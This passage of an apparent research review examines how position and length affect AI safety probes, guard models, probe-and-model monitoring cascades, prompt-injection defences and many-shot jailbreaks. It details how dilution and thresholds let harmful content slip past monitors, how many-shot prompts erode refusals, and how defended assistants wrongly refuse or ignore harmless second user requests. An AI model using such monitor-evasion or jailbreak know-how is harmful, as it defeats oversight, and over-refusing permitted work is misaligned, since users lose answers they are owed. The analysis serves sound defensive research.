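Kramár and colleagues pooled the results for the three placements, so their long-input tests show the effects of input length and the harmful content's share of the input much more clearly than any effect of position. The placements also leave most of the input's interior untested, because a request just before the last of several repositories probably comes late in the prompt.

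The pooled figures still limit how much position could have mattered to some classifiers. If the researchers used each placement equally often, there were 77 attacks per placement. The mean probe missed all but two attacks overall, so it missed at least 75 of the 77 at every placement. The two MultiMax probes that missed no attacks had no weak position in this test. But Flash-Lite's 128 misses could include every attack at one placement and none at another, or they could be spread evenly.

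Most of the pooling rules don't depend on token order, since shuffling a set of token scores wouldn't change their mean, attention-weighted mean or maximum. Position can still affect the scores, because each token's activations depend on the text before it. If a harmful request comes first, a model that processes text from left to right gives the request's tokens the same activations however much code follows, so adding code can't lower the maximum. If the request comes last, the model has already processed all the code, which may change the request's activations and scores. The rolling-window probe's few misses might therefore be mostly late requests, but the pooled results aren't enough to confirm this.

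Detection also depends on when the probe's score is checked. Kramár and colleagues scored complete prompts. A monitor that checked the running mean after every token would detect harmful content more easily near the beginning of the input. In the earlier example, a harmful passage at the start would keep the running mean above 0 until token 250, so the monitor would catch it immediately. After 5,000 filler tokens, the same passage would raise the running mean only to −0.95.

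Alfano and colleagues measured how detection varied with the number of tokens before a segment. Detection fell as that number grew, for both probes and language-model classifiers, but their recurrent probe performed best throughout. This is closer to a test of position, but the segments at different depths had different content, and only 29 sessions had segments with at least 128,000 tokens before them. The researchers therefore don't attribute the decline to context length alone.

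### Probes that read only the last token

Some probes avoid pooling by reading a single activation, usually at the end of the prompt. They depend on the language model having carried the relevant information to that position. This can work well on short texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares readouts on texts of at most 512 tokens using AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. AUROC was 0.952 for the last token, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. Averaging over the response alone gave 0.932, so including the prompt accounted for much of the mean's disadvantage.

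Probes that read only the last token are less reliable when other text surrounds the harmful request. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested such probes on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes detected about 95% of plain harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates, which are texts meant to get around a model's safety training.

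Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. The original request could be located in 279 of the missed prompts, and the probe detected every one of them at the request's own tokens, despite having missed them at the end of the prompt. The templates add misleading framing as well as length, so this isn't a pure test of position.

Taking the maximum score over all tokens flagged every jailbreak prompt, but also every prompt in XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. These probes were trained only on last-token activations, so their scores on other tokens were unreliable. The MultiMax probes in the Gemini study were instead trained on whole sequences.

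Doda had more success with a statistical model of how activations change across a prompt. It recovered 90% to 94% of the missed jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. But its score is an average over the user's tokens, so a lot of filler could dilute it. Doda lists tests that control for length as future work.

Reading only one token also makes a probe sensitive to small changes near that token. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each message, mostly near the end. At a 1% false alarm rate, a last-token probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while probes that pooled the whole message lost at most 0.5 percentage points. When every second word had a typo, the mean-pooled probe lost 16.8 points, and the attention-weighted and maximum-based probes lost about 4 each.

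A typo's effect on activations fell below 15% of its original size within about 10 tokens. David and colleagues used this decay to protect the last-token probe. They added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, retrained the probe to read the end of that text, and removed the text before the assistant answered. Typing errors near the end of the message then lowered the probe's performance by only 0.6 points. The results come from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the method addresses disturbances near the end of a message, not a harmful passage hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier.

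A probe can also learn which tokens to use. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports that learned combinations of tokens and layers detected toxic chat better than fixed readouts did. The methods ranked in the same order on three model architectures.

### Cascades of probes and language models

A cascade uses a probe to decide which inputs a language model should also check, since the language model is slower and uses more compute. The operator sets two thresholds. An input passes if its probe score is at or below the lower threshold, and the system treats it as harmful if the score is at or above the upper one. The language model judges only the inputs in between. With thresholds of −0.5 and +2, for example, an input that scores +0.3 goes to the language model.

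Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every input. They put the share of inputs sent to Flash at 8% in most of the paper but at about 3% in an appendix. The uncertainty ranges for most options overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving. Sending more inputs to Flash eventually increased the error, presumably because the probe was more accurate than Flash on inputs with extreme scores.

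Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also found that probes work well as the first stage of a cascade. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both deployed cascades of this kind. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence for monitoring the company's own AI agents: activation probes, a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

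The pooling rule matters even more in a cascade, because the language model never receives the harmful inputs that the probe passes and so can't correct those errors. In the earlier example, a mean-pooled probe gives the 10,000-token input with the harmful passage a score of −0.975, while an entirely harmless input scores −1. Both are far below the lower threshold of −0.5, so both pass without review. A threshold low enough to separate them would send almost any harmless input with slightly higher scores to the language model, and the cascade would lose most of its savings. Doda points out the same weakness in SafeSwitch, a system that activates a second refusal component only if its last-token probe detects harm.

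## Defences that learn to distrust the end of a prompt

A model can also make the opposite error and refuse or ignore harmless text because it comes late in the prompt. The clearest evidence comes from defences against prompt injection. Many applications give a language model a trusted instruction together with outside text, such as a web page or an email. In a prompt injection, someone puts an instruction in the outside text to make the model follow it instead of the trusted one.

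One common defence is to train the assistant itself on simulated injections. Unlike a guard model, the assistant doesn't label text, so its false alarms appear as missing answers.

### How lateness becomes a cue

The defence in *StruQ* (2024) starts from an ordinary collection of instructions, accompanying data and answers. The researchers left half of the examples unchanged. They added a second instruction from elsewhere in the collection to the end of the data in the other half, sometimes after a fake answer that makes the first task look finished. The correct output is always the answer to the first instruction.

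*SecAlign* (2024) also places its injections at the end, but trains the model on two contrasting outputs for each input. For example, the trusted instruction might be to write a Python function, and the data might contain a description of the function followed by a question about whether dinosaurs exist. Training makes the model more likely to write the function and less likely to answer the question about dinosaurs.

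A model could learn either of two rules from these examples.

| Input | Ignore instructions in the data | Ignore instructions after the first |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, then data (training) | Correct | Correct |
| Instruction, data, injected instruction (training) | Correct | Correct |
| Two requests from the user (deployment) | Answers both | Answers only the first |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the training loss gives no reason to prefer the first.

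Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that a model can lower its loss by relying on position if position predicts the training label much better than intent does. StruQ and SecAlign are an extreme case because the injected instructions are themselves harmless. A question about dinosaurs has the same intent whether it comes from the user or from a web page, so intent doesn't help predict the label. The text's role does distinguish the two cases, but the roles always appear in the same order in these training sets.

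### Two harmless questions in one prompt

Li and colleagues tested for the shortcut by joining two unrelated, harmless questions in one prompt and asking for both answers. They used Llama-3 and Mistral models with each of the two defences. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and AIME 2024 (competition mathematics). The table shows what percentage of the first and second questions the models refused.

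| Model | MMLU, first | MMLU, second | GPQA, first | GPQA, second | AIME, first | AIME, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6% | 90% | 14% | 66% | 0% | 13% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 4% | 34% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2% | 62% | 14% | 34% | 0% | 40% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1% | 90% | 6% | 74% | 0% | 33% |

The refusal rate was higher for problems in second place than in first in all 12 comparisons. The AIME results are weak evidence on their own, because 30 problems make only 15 pairs, so the 13% for Llama-3 with StruQ is two problems. The MMLU differences are far too large to be due to chance.

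Accuracy fell mainly because the models left questions unanswered. Llama-3 with StruQ got 60% of MMLU questions right when they came first and 5% when they came second. It answered only a tenth of the second questions, but got about half of those right. Of the questions it answered, Mistral with SecAlign got 31% right when they came first and 37% when they came second.

It's less clear how the undefended models compare, because the paper describes their results inconsistently. The reported refusal rates for second questions are at most 8%, except for Mistral on GPQA, where the rates are 16% for second questions and 24% for first questions. An appendix describes these as results for questions asked one at a time, but the main text says the researchers tested every model on both single and joined questions. If the appendix is right, these figures don't show how an undefended model responds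 to a second question.

A smaller experiment fills part of this gap. Li and colleagues combined five MMLU questions into each of 173 prompts and compared Mistral with and without StruQ. The undefended model's response rate stayed stable across the five positions. With StruQ, it dropped sharply from the second question onwards, and accuracy kept falling for later questions.

Li and colleagues interpret this as suspicion that increases with position. They sampled the questions independently, so the effect is unlikely to come from harder questions appearing later.

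### How much of this is intended?

In these experiments, Li and colleagues counted a refusal whenever they couldn't extract an answer from the output, including when the model answered the first question and stopped. StruQ and SecAlign train models to stop there when the second question is an injection. Neither teaches the model to call a request harmful or to decline it. A 90% refusal rate therefore doesn't show that the model classified the second question as an attack.

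Part of the effect may also come from where the second question was placed in the prompt. In the Llama-3 prompts, the system message asked for both answers, the user's message contained the first question, and a separate message labelled "input" contained the second. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the defence, uses the "input" label for untrusted data. Under that convention, a model that ignores a question in the "input" message is doing roughly what its developers wanted.

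This defence of the Llama-3 results has two problems. The trusted system message explicitly asked for both answers, so an ideal model would have used the second question as data for that task. The original SecAlign format for Llama-3 also had no "input" label and treated the user's whole message as data. If the tested models learned that format, the first question was in the data section too, and the second came under an unfamiliar label. Either way, the two questions differed in both label and position, so the Llama-3 results can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other.

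The Mistral prompts give a better test because both questions were in the same instruction block, with no label between them. The defended models still refused 62% and 90% of the MMLU questions that came second, so a difference in labels can't fully explain the refusals.

However, *SecAlign* separates the trusted instruction from the data with only a space when it trains Mistral. The model had no clear marker, so order was one of the few cues it could learn from. The prompts also ended with a reminder to answer both questions, and a model trained to ignore late instructions might have ignored the reminder too.

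The defences probably work roughly as trained, but the training doesn't distinguish an injected instruction from a user's second request. Leaving one of a user's two questions unanswered is an error, whatever the cause.

These results come from defended assistants and may not apply to separate classifiers. Li and colleagues also tested five external prompt classifiers, including Prompt Guard 2, but only to see whether words common in attacks caused false alarms. They didn't test whether these classifiers are more likely to flag harmless text when it comes late in the prompt.

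### Where training and test sets put attacks

Developers have a good reason to train defences on simulated injections placed at the end, where they are most dangerous. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) added plain injected instructions to documents and gave the documents to an undefended Llama-3 model. The model followed 4% of the instructions at the start of a document, 6% in the middle and 47% at the end.

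For the same reason, the StruQ researchers also put injections at the end of the data in their tests, so the tests can't reveal a weakness at other positions. They checked ordinary usefulness with 805 tasks that each have a single instruction, so a model wouldn't score lower for ignoring every later instruction. Llama scored 67.2% without the defence and 67.6% with it.

SecAlign varied the position of the injections in one test, using 9,100 examples from the SEP benchmark. The injections included a request for the model to ignore its previous instructions.

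| Position in the data | Success without defence | Success with SecAlign | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 54.7% | 11.0% | 80% |
| Middle | 39.5% | 3.6% | 91% |
| End | 64.0% | 6.5% | 90% |

The defence was weakest against injections at the start of the prompt. It worked as well against injections in the middle as against those at the end, even though training had included none in the middle, so the model must have learned more than a fixed rule about the last sentence.

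Separate classifiers can also learn to rely on position from their training data. Chen, Li and colleagues trained detectors on documents with injections only at the start, only in the middle or only at the end. Each detector worked well at the position it had trained on and much worse at others. The one trained on the middle transferred best. These documents were short, so this effect is different from the weaker detection of content in the middle of long inputs.

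Existing detectors also had different weak positions. When prompted to look for injections in passages from the SQuAD question-answering dataset, Llama-3 caught 34% of plain injections at the start and 93% at the end. The original Prompt Guard caught 91% at the start, 97% in the middle and 83% at the end. If the structure of language models were the main cause of these weaknesses, we might expect more similar patterns, though the two systems differ in architecture.

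Published counts of attack positions would help developers find this problem before training. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of web pages for testing injection detectors, breaks down its attacks by placement. But counts of attacks alone aren't enough, because a training set could spread its attacks evenly and still teach the shortcut if it has no harmless instructions in the same places.

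### Varying the position of attacks

The obvious remedy is to vary where attacks appear in training. Chen, Li and colleagues trained an encoder on SQuAD passages, of which 40% were clean, 15% had an injection at the start, 30% in the middle and 15% at the end. The encoder caught at least 98% of plain injections at every position, even in documents from another dataset, TriviaQA.

It also wrongly flagged 12% of the clean TriviaQA documents but none of the clean SQuAD passages. Varying the position doesn't stop a classifier from raising false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of text.

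The Meta-SecAlign team tested the remedy in a defended assistant and found a clearer example of the shortcut than in the two-question experiments. They trained Llama 3.3 70B with injections only at the end, then gave it a system message with instructions for using tools and a user's request to read a file and adjust a rent payment. The model returned an empty answer. Ignoring the last instruction was clearly an error because it came from the user and was in the trusted part of the prompt.

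For the new training set, the team put 45% of the injections at the start of the data and 45% at the end. The other 10% imitated extra conversation turns and had to stay at the end. After training on this set, the model called the file-reading tool.

The new method also used training answers that Llama itself wrote before the defence training, whereas SecAlign had used answers from an older OpenAI model. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, with no attack present. The undefended model completed 59.8%.

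| Source of training answers | Injections at the end only | At the start or end |
|---|---|---|
| Older OpenAI model | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama itself | 15.5% | 84.5% |

Varying the position raised the score by 69 points with Llama's own answers, but by only 9 points with the older answers, which left the model far below its undefended level. The position shortcut was therefore one of at least two problems, and most of the improvement required fixing both.

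The 69 points probably overstate the effect of removing the shortcut, since the final score is 25 points above the undefended model's. The team found that the defended model failed to call a tool and got stuck repeating calls, both less often, but couldn't explain why. They saw no such gain in the three other models they tested on AgentDojo, which all lost 1 to 2 points after the full training.

On GPQA, the benefit was smaller, and accuracy didn't exceed the undefended score of 50.0%. Varying the position raised accuracy from 38.9% to 48.0% with Llama's own answers.

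The new model still resisted most ordinary injections. The success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark rose from 0% to 1.9%, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model. The new model also resisted injections in the middle of news articles, although its training set had no examples with injections in that position. Attacks optimised against the model still succeeded 47% of the time on another benchmark.

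Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, found a similar difference between the old and new defences. They measured what AI agents did on the first step of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, before the agents had read any outside text. Llama-3 and Mistral models with SecAlign refused on 47% and 46% of tasks, while the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model refused on none. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the new defence also used different training answers and Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3.

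Even with the varied training set, a model could fit every example by following only the first instruction, because an injection at the start of the data still comes after the trusted instruction. The AgentDojo scores suggest that the 70-billion-parameter model didn't learn this form of the shortcut, since it followed user requests that came after a system message full of instructions. Training on prompts that each contain several trusted instructions would penalise the shortcut directly.

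### Marking the boundary more clearly

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found the opposite shortcut, in which a model follows only the text nearest the beginning. They trained Llama-3 to follow the system message and treat the user's message as data. In one test, the system message told the model to check a password, and the user's message contained an attack meant to make it output a different word. The model resisted every attack until the researchers inserted general instructions, such as advice to be accurate, before the password instruction, and its success rate then dropped below 50%.

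The inserted text changed the prompt's content as well as the position of the password instruction. To isolate the effect of position, Wang and colleagues kept the words the same and changed only the position numbers that the model uses to track token order. As they changed the numbers to place the password instruction further from the beginning, the model gradually stopped treating it as an instruction. This is stronger evidence for a position shortcut than the two-question results, because only position changed.

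Training on prompts with extra text before the main instruction reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Wang and colleagues got better results by leaving a gap of 256 or 512 in the position numbers between the system message and the user's message. If the last system token is number 40 and the gap is 256, the first user token becomes number 297 instead of 41. The order within each message stays the same, but each user token's position is a stronger signal that it belongs to a different role.

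With the gap, both Llama-3 and Gemma 2 resisted more attacks than models trained on the same data with ordinary numbering, including when extra text came before the main instruction. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks fell slightly, from 98% to 97% with the smaller gap and 96% with the larger one. The method needs access to the model's internals. The tests covered only two roles, so it's unclear how well the method would work in an agent that reads many tool results and user messages in turn.

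## Many harmful examples before the final request

Most of the inputs so far surround a harmful passage with harmless text, but a harmful many-shot prompt is harmful almost throughout. It puts many example exchanges before the final request, each showing an assistant answering a request it should refuse. That request is at the end of the input, where many guard models detect harmful prompts relatively well. Even so, as the number of examples grows, assistants become more likely to comply with the final request and some guard models become less likely to flag the prompt.

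### How examples change the answer

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next English word without being told to and without any change to its parameters.

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simple theory of how the same ability can weaken refusals. It treats a model as a mixture of a harmful component, with weight λ, and a safe component, with weight 1 − λ. Safety training makes λ small but not zero. Each harmful example is at least e^Δ times as likely under the harmful component as under the safe one, so it multiplies the odds of the harmful component by at least that factor.

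Suppose λ is 0.001 and Δ is 1. The odds start at 1 to 999. After 7 examples they are about even, and after 10 they are 22 to 1. If safety training had made λ a thousand times smaller, reaching even odds would take 14 examples instead of 7. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/λ.

The theory assumes that examples change only the weights of the two components, which is unlikely to be exactly true of a real model. But *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) provides support for the general idea. The researchers used fine-tuning to suppress a behaviour, then tried to bring it back with examples. A formula that treats the examples as evidence accurately predicted when the behaviour would return.

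### The power law

The best-known measurements are in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024), which used Anthropic's Claude 2.0 for most of its experiments. Five harmful examples before the final request had no effect on the model, while 256 consistently led it to give harmful answers to several kinds of request. On one set of requests, the rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

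The researchers also measured the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A probability of 1% gives 4.6, 50% gives 0.69 and 100% gives 0. This measure can show a model moving towards compliance while it still refuses almost every time. For n examples, the average followed a power law:

negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K.

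C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls as examples are added, and K is its floor. For long answers, K can be well above zero because even a model that is certain to comply could word its answer in many ways.

With the invented values C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the negative log-likelihood for 64 examples is 8/√64 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 37%. Doubling to 128 examples lowers it to 0.71, which corresponds to a probability of 49%. Each further doubling multiplies the negative log-likelihood by 0.71 again.

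This pattern held for all five models that Anil and colleagues compared, and also on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. The researchers therefore suspect that ordinary in-context learning causes the effect. One candidate mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier passage resembling the current one and copies what came next. Simplified mathematical models of induction heads also produce power laws, but the researchers didn't test whether they cause the effect in real models. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper curves, which is consistent with their being better at in-context learning on many tasks.

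### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised C but didn't reduce α. This was true of both supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good ones. The next table continues the invented example, giving the probability of a harmful answer to show why it matters whether training changes C or α.

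| Examples | Original curve | C doubled | α halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

Doubling C and halving α work equally well at 16 examples. But if C doubles, a prompt with four times as many examples restores the original probability, while a lower α makes each doubling of the number of examples less effective. Raising C might be enough for a model with a short context window, since the prompt would run out of room before it held enough examples to compensate.

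Training on many-shot prompts gave the same result. The researchers trained models to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to 10 harmful examples and tested them with up to 30. C rose again and α barely changed. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), says this kind of training "merely delayed" the harmful answers.

Changing the prompt worked better in one case. With 205 examples and requests about deception, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals at the start lowered this only to 54%, while adding written warnings at both the start and the end lowered it to 2%. The two defences differ in content as well as position, so this comparison doesn't show that the warning at the end caused the larger drop.

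### Flattening the curve in a small model

Later work found that fine-tuning can lower the slope after all. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples. These included ordinary conversations, a few number puzzles that require in-context learning, and many-shot prompts that end in an appropriate answer.

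They combined this with input sanitisation, where the operator removes the special markers for user and assistant turns from a user's text. Half of their many-shot training prompts used imitation markers, as an attacker might after sanitisation. The table shows the percentage of answers that a language-model judge rated appropriate after 48 examples, or 28 for the third set.

| Test set | Original model | Sanitised input | Fine-tuned | Both |
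|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

On the insults set, the slope of the curve on logarithmic scales went from −0.013 in the original model to +0.001 after fine-tuning, so further examples no longer made an insult more likely. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope was still −0.011 after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would start to fail on that set at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

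Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differs from the earlier one because they trained on imitation markers. The length of their training prompts is another likely reason. Those prompts contained up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the type, and the tests stopped at 48, so the flat curves cover only lengths that the model had trained on. Anil and colleagues tested prompts up to three times as long as those in training. Ackerman and Panickssery kept to 8,192 tokens, which they give as the model's limit, but Llama 3.1 accepts about 128,000, so they could have tested their estimate for 256 examples directly.

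Sanitisation may also help larger models less. The researchers suspect that this small model simply failed to recognise the imitation markers as conversation turns.

The fine-tuned model kept its ability to learn from harmless examples and refused fewer harmless requests than the original model. Its style got slightly worse. In ordinary conversations from a public chat collection, one judge preferred the original model's answers 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22% of the time.

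### One refusal after the request

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called SafeEnd, which adds a single example of a harmful request and a refusal after the final request, immediately before the model starts its answer. The same example is used for every model and every request, and the method requires no training.

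The paper compares other placements, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and prompts with 32 harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two standard test sets.

| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Middle of the harmful examples | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the final request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

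The start and middle results are good evidence of a recency effect, in which later text influences the answer more than earlier text. The refusal example comes before the final request in both cases, and moving it later lowers the success rate by 16 to 18 points. The much larger drop in the last row is harder to interpret, because the refusal example now comes after the request and is also closer to the answer. Placing the refusal example between the last harmful example and the final request would separate the two effects, but the researchers didn't test this.

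Results on harmless tasks make it unlikely that models generally refuse because they no longer treat the earlier request as the one to answer. With SafeEnd, Llama's score on a set of school maths problems fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%, so it was still answering the question before the refusal example. Wrong refusals on two sets of harmless requests rose by less than half a point for Llama and by at most 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

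SafeEnd also worked when the prompts grew to 256 harmful examples, where the attack success rate on Llama stayed at or below about 4%. The size of the improvement is less certain because the paper gives inconsistent figures for Qwen. Without the defence, Qwen's rate is 39.5% at 32 examples in one place, but 22.0% at 32 examples and 39.5% at 256 in another. With the defence, it was 3.5%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain the harmful examples' effect as a temporary form of fine-tuning. They plotted the activations at the last token of the prompt in two dimensions. With one harmful example, the activations for a fixed request lay among those of harmful prompts. They moved steadily as examples were added, and with 16 they lay among those of harmless prompts. The shift might mean that the model no longer represented the request as harmful, or only that it was about to comply. The second reading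 fits the work on harmfulness and refusal described earlier, in which activations at the end of the whole prompt clustered by whether the model refused.

The mathematical argument has gaps too. It approximates the shift as an average over the examples rather than a sum, so it doesn't by itself explain why more examples have a larger effect. The paper also describes the refusal example as pulling the request's own activations back, but text after the request can't change those activations in a model that reads from left to right. The refusal example must instead affect the tokens that follow it, where the model starts its answer.

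### Mixing in harmless examples

If examples teach a model simply to comply, examples of harmless requests with helpful answers should also weaken refusals. Dai and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* with four models and 1,404 harmful requests. They ran each request with two random selections of examples and counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance.

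When the total number of examples stayed the same, compliance in three models generally rose as the fraction of harmful examples increased. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance changed little.

The researchers then held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They fitted a formula in which the log-odds of compliance change by β·ln(b + 1), where b is the number of harmless examples. The last column applies the formula with b = 31.

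| Model | β | Effect of 31 harmless examples on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Multiplied by 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Multiplied by 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | No significant effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Multiplied by 1.12 |

For Gemma, a 50% chance of compliance would fall to 33%. The harmless examples came first in these prompts, so the harmful ones stayed just as close to the final request. The harmless examples also made the prompts longer, which may account for some of the drop.

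The effect also depends on training. An early version of OLMo that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning became more likely to comply with harmful requests when given more harmless examples (β = +0.092). The effect disappeared after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. OLMo was the only model with intermediate versions available to test, so other models may differ.

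Dai and Patel also isolated the effect of position better than the SafeEnd study did. They arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in five orders, which kept the number of examples and the harmful fraction the same. In the three susceptible models, compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, lower in alternating and random orders, and lowest when the harmful examples came first or in the middle. Compliance varied by about 35 points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo, but by only 1 or 2 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

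Harmful examples at the beginning had about the same effect as those in the middle, unlike the U-shaped pattern in the question-answering studies. The effect depended on whether any harmful examples were close to the final request. The order can even determine whether the examples have any effect. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Gemma complied with 51% of requests when the harmful ones came last and with 22% to 32% in the other orders. Without any examples, it complied with 22%.

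Llama complied with 34% of requests when the prompt had no examples. With the same 16 and 48 examples, it complied with only 16% to 20% in three of the orders. In those orders, prompts containing harmful examples led to more refusals than prompts with no examples. A test that uses only harmful examples would not show this.

Dai and Patel also checked whether the models copied the format of the examples. When every example answer began with the same neutral word, Llama used that word in 87% of its refusals. Gemma almost never copied such an opening when it refused, but often did when it complied. A model can therefore copy the form of the examples without copying their behaviour, which is relevant to guard models because they have to return their labels in a fixed form.

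### Guard models and many-shot prompts

A guard model should find a harmful many-shot prompt easy to label, because almost any part of it is enough to justify "unsafe". In *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues tested six guard models on 320 such prompts, with a median length of about 21,000 words. Mean unsafe recall fell from 93.3% in the group of prompts labelled 4,000 words to 39.4% in the group labelled 64,000. (The longest prompt actually has 58,004 words.)

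Dilution can't explain this drop, because the text around the final request is harmful too. The drop also occurs mainly in some of the guards.

| Guard | Unsafe recall, all lengths |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 100% |
| PolyGuard | 99.7% |
| NemotronGuard V3 | 80.6% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 75.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 10.6% |

Qwen3Guard missed none of the 320 prompts and PolyGuard missed one. The mean at the longest length was 39.4%, so the other four classifiers must have averaged only about 10% there.

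Differences in context windows don't explain the gap. Llama Guard 3 and the two NemotronGuards use Llama 3.1 8B, whose window is large enough for all of these prompts, while the two best guards use Qwen models with shorter standard windows. Length probably contributes, since recall also fell when copies of a harmful passage filled the whole input. The examples may also lead the guard to continue the conversation instead of classifying it. The study doesn't separate these causes. Doing so would require a comparison with harmful text of the same length that isn't a series of exchanges.

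YuFeng-XGuard's score is low mainly because its output contained neither label on 282 of the 320 prompts, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the examples overriding its output format. It correctly labelled another 34 prompts "unsafe" and mislabelled only about 4 as "safe". Its recall of 10.6% is therefore a poor measure of whether it detected the harm. An application that blocked every input without a valid label would have stopped 99% of these prompts, while one that let those inputs through would have stopped 11%.

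Chunking raised recall to 100% for all six guards. With chunking, a guard never processes a long input or the full run of examples at once. The test is also easy because a prompt is flagged if any of its chunks is flagged. If a guard caught only half of the harmful chunks, and its errors were independent, it would miss all of 20 chunks about once in a million prompts. Attention-head sharpening, which is meant to counter dilution, raised mean recall only from 73.6% to 79.8%.

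The test set has no harmless prompts, so it can't show how often chunking would flag long runs of harmless examples, which people use to teach a model an ordinary task.

### Evidence from 2026 models

The effect persists in some newer assistants. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports tests on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, with prompts that can combine text and images. The jailbreak success rate rose with the number of harmful examples in every model, and also with the fraction of examples that were harmful. The paper interprets harmless examples as evidence against the harmful behaviour. This interpretation fits Dai and Patel's results for Gemma and Llama but not those for OLMo or GPT-OSS-20B, so it may not hold for every model.

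A provider's filters can stop these prompts before they reach the assistant. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a follow-up test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which prompts with 256 harmful examples never succeeded, in two sets of 50 attempts and one of 80. OpenAI's filters blocked them under its policies on cyber and biological misuse. A deployed filter can therefore recognise long runs of harmful examples, at least on those subjects, although several open guard models miss them. The test does not measure how GPT-5.6 Sol itself would have responded.

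## How placement changes a model's own refusals

If no filter stops a harmful prompt, the assistant's own refusal is the last safeguard. Refusing a prompt takes more steps than labelling it. When a user asks for a translation of an email that contains a threat, a guard model only has to detect the threat. The assistant has to detect it while working on the translation, treat it as a reason not to translate, and then decline. If each step independently succeeded 90% of the time, the assistant would refuse 73% of the time.

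Placement could affect any of the three steps, and it can also affect how well the assistant does the task. If an assistant translating a long email overlooks a threat in the middle, it won't refuse, but it may leave the threat out of the translation. A test that counts only refusals would miss that part of the effect.

### Harmful requests about long documents

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful instructions alongside long documents. The dataset has 1,543 pairs of a document and an instruction, and the documents average 5,424 words. The instructions cover six kinds of task: question answering, writing, brainstorming, summarising, rewriting and role-play. In one pair, the document is a study of how Americans use the term "fake news", and the instruction asks for a false message about stock prices.

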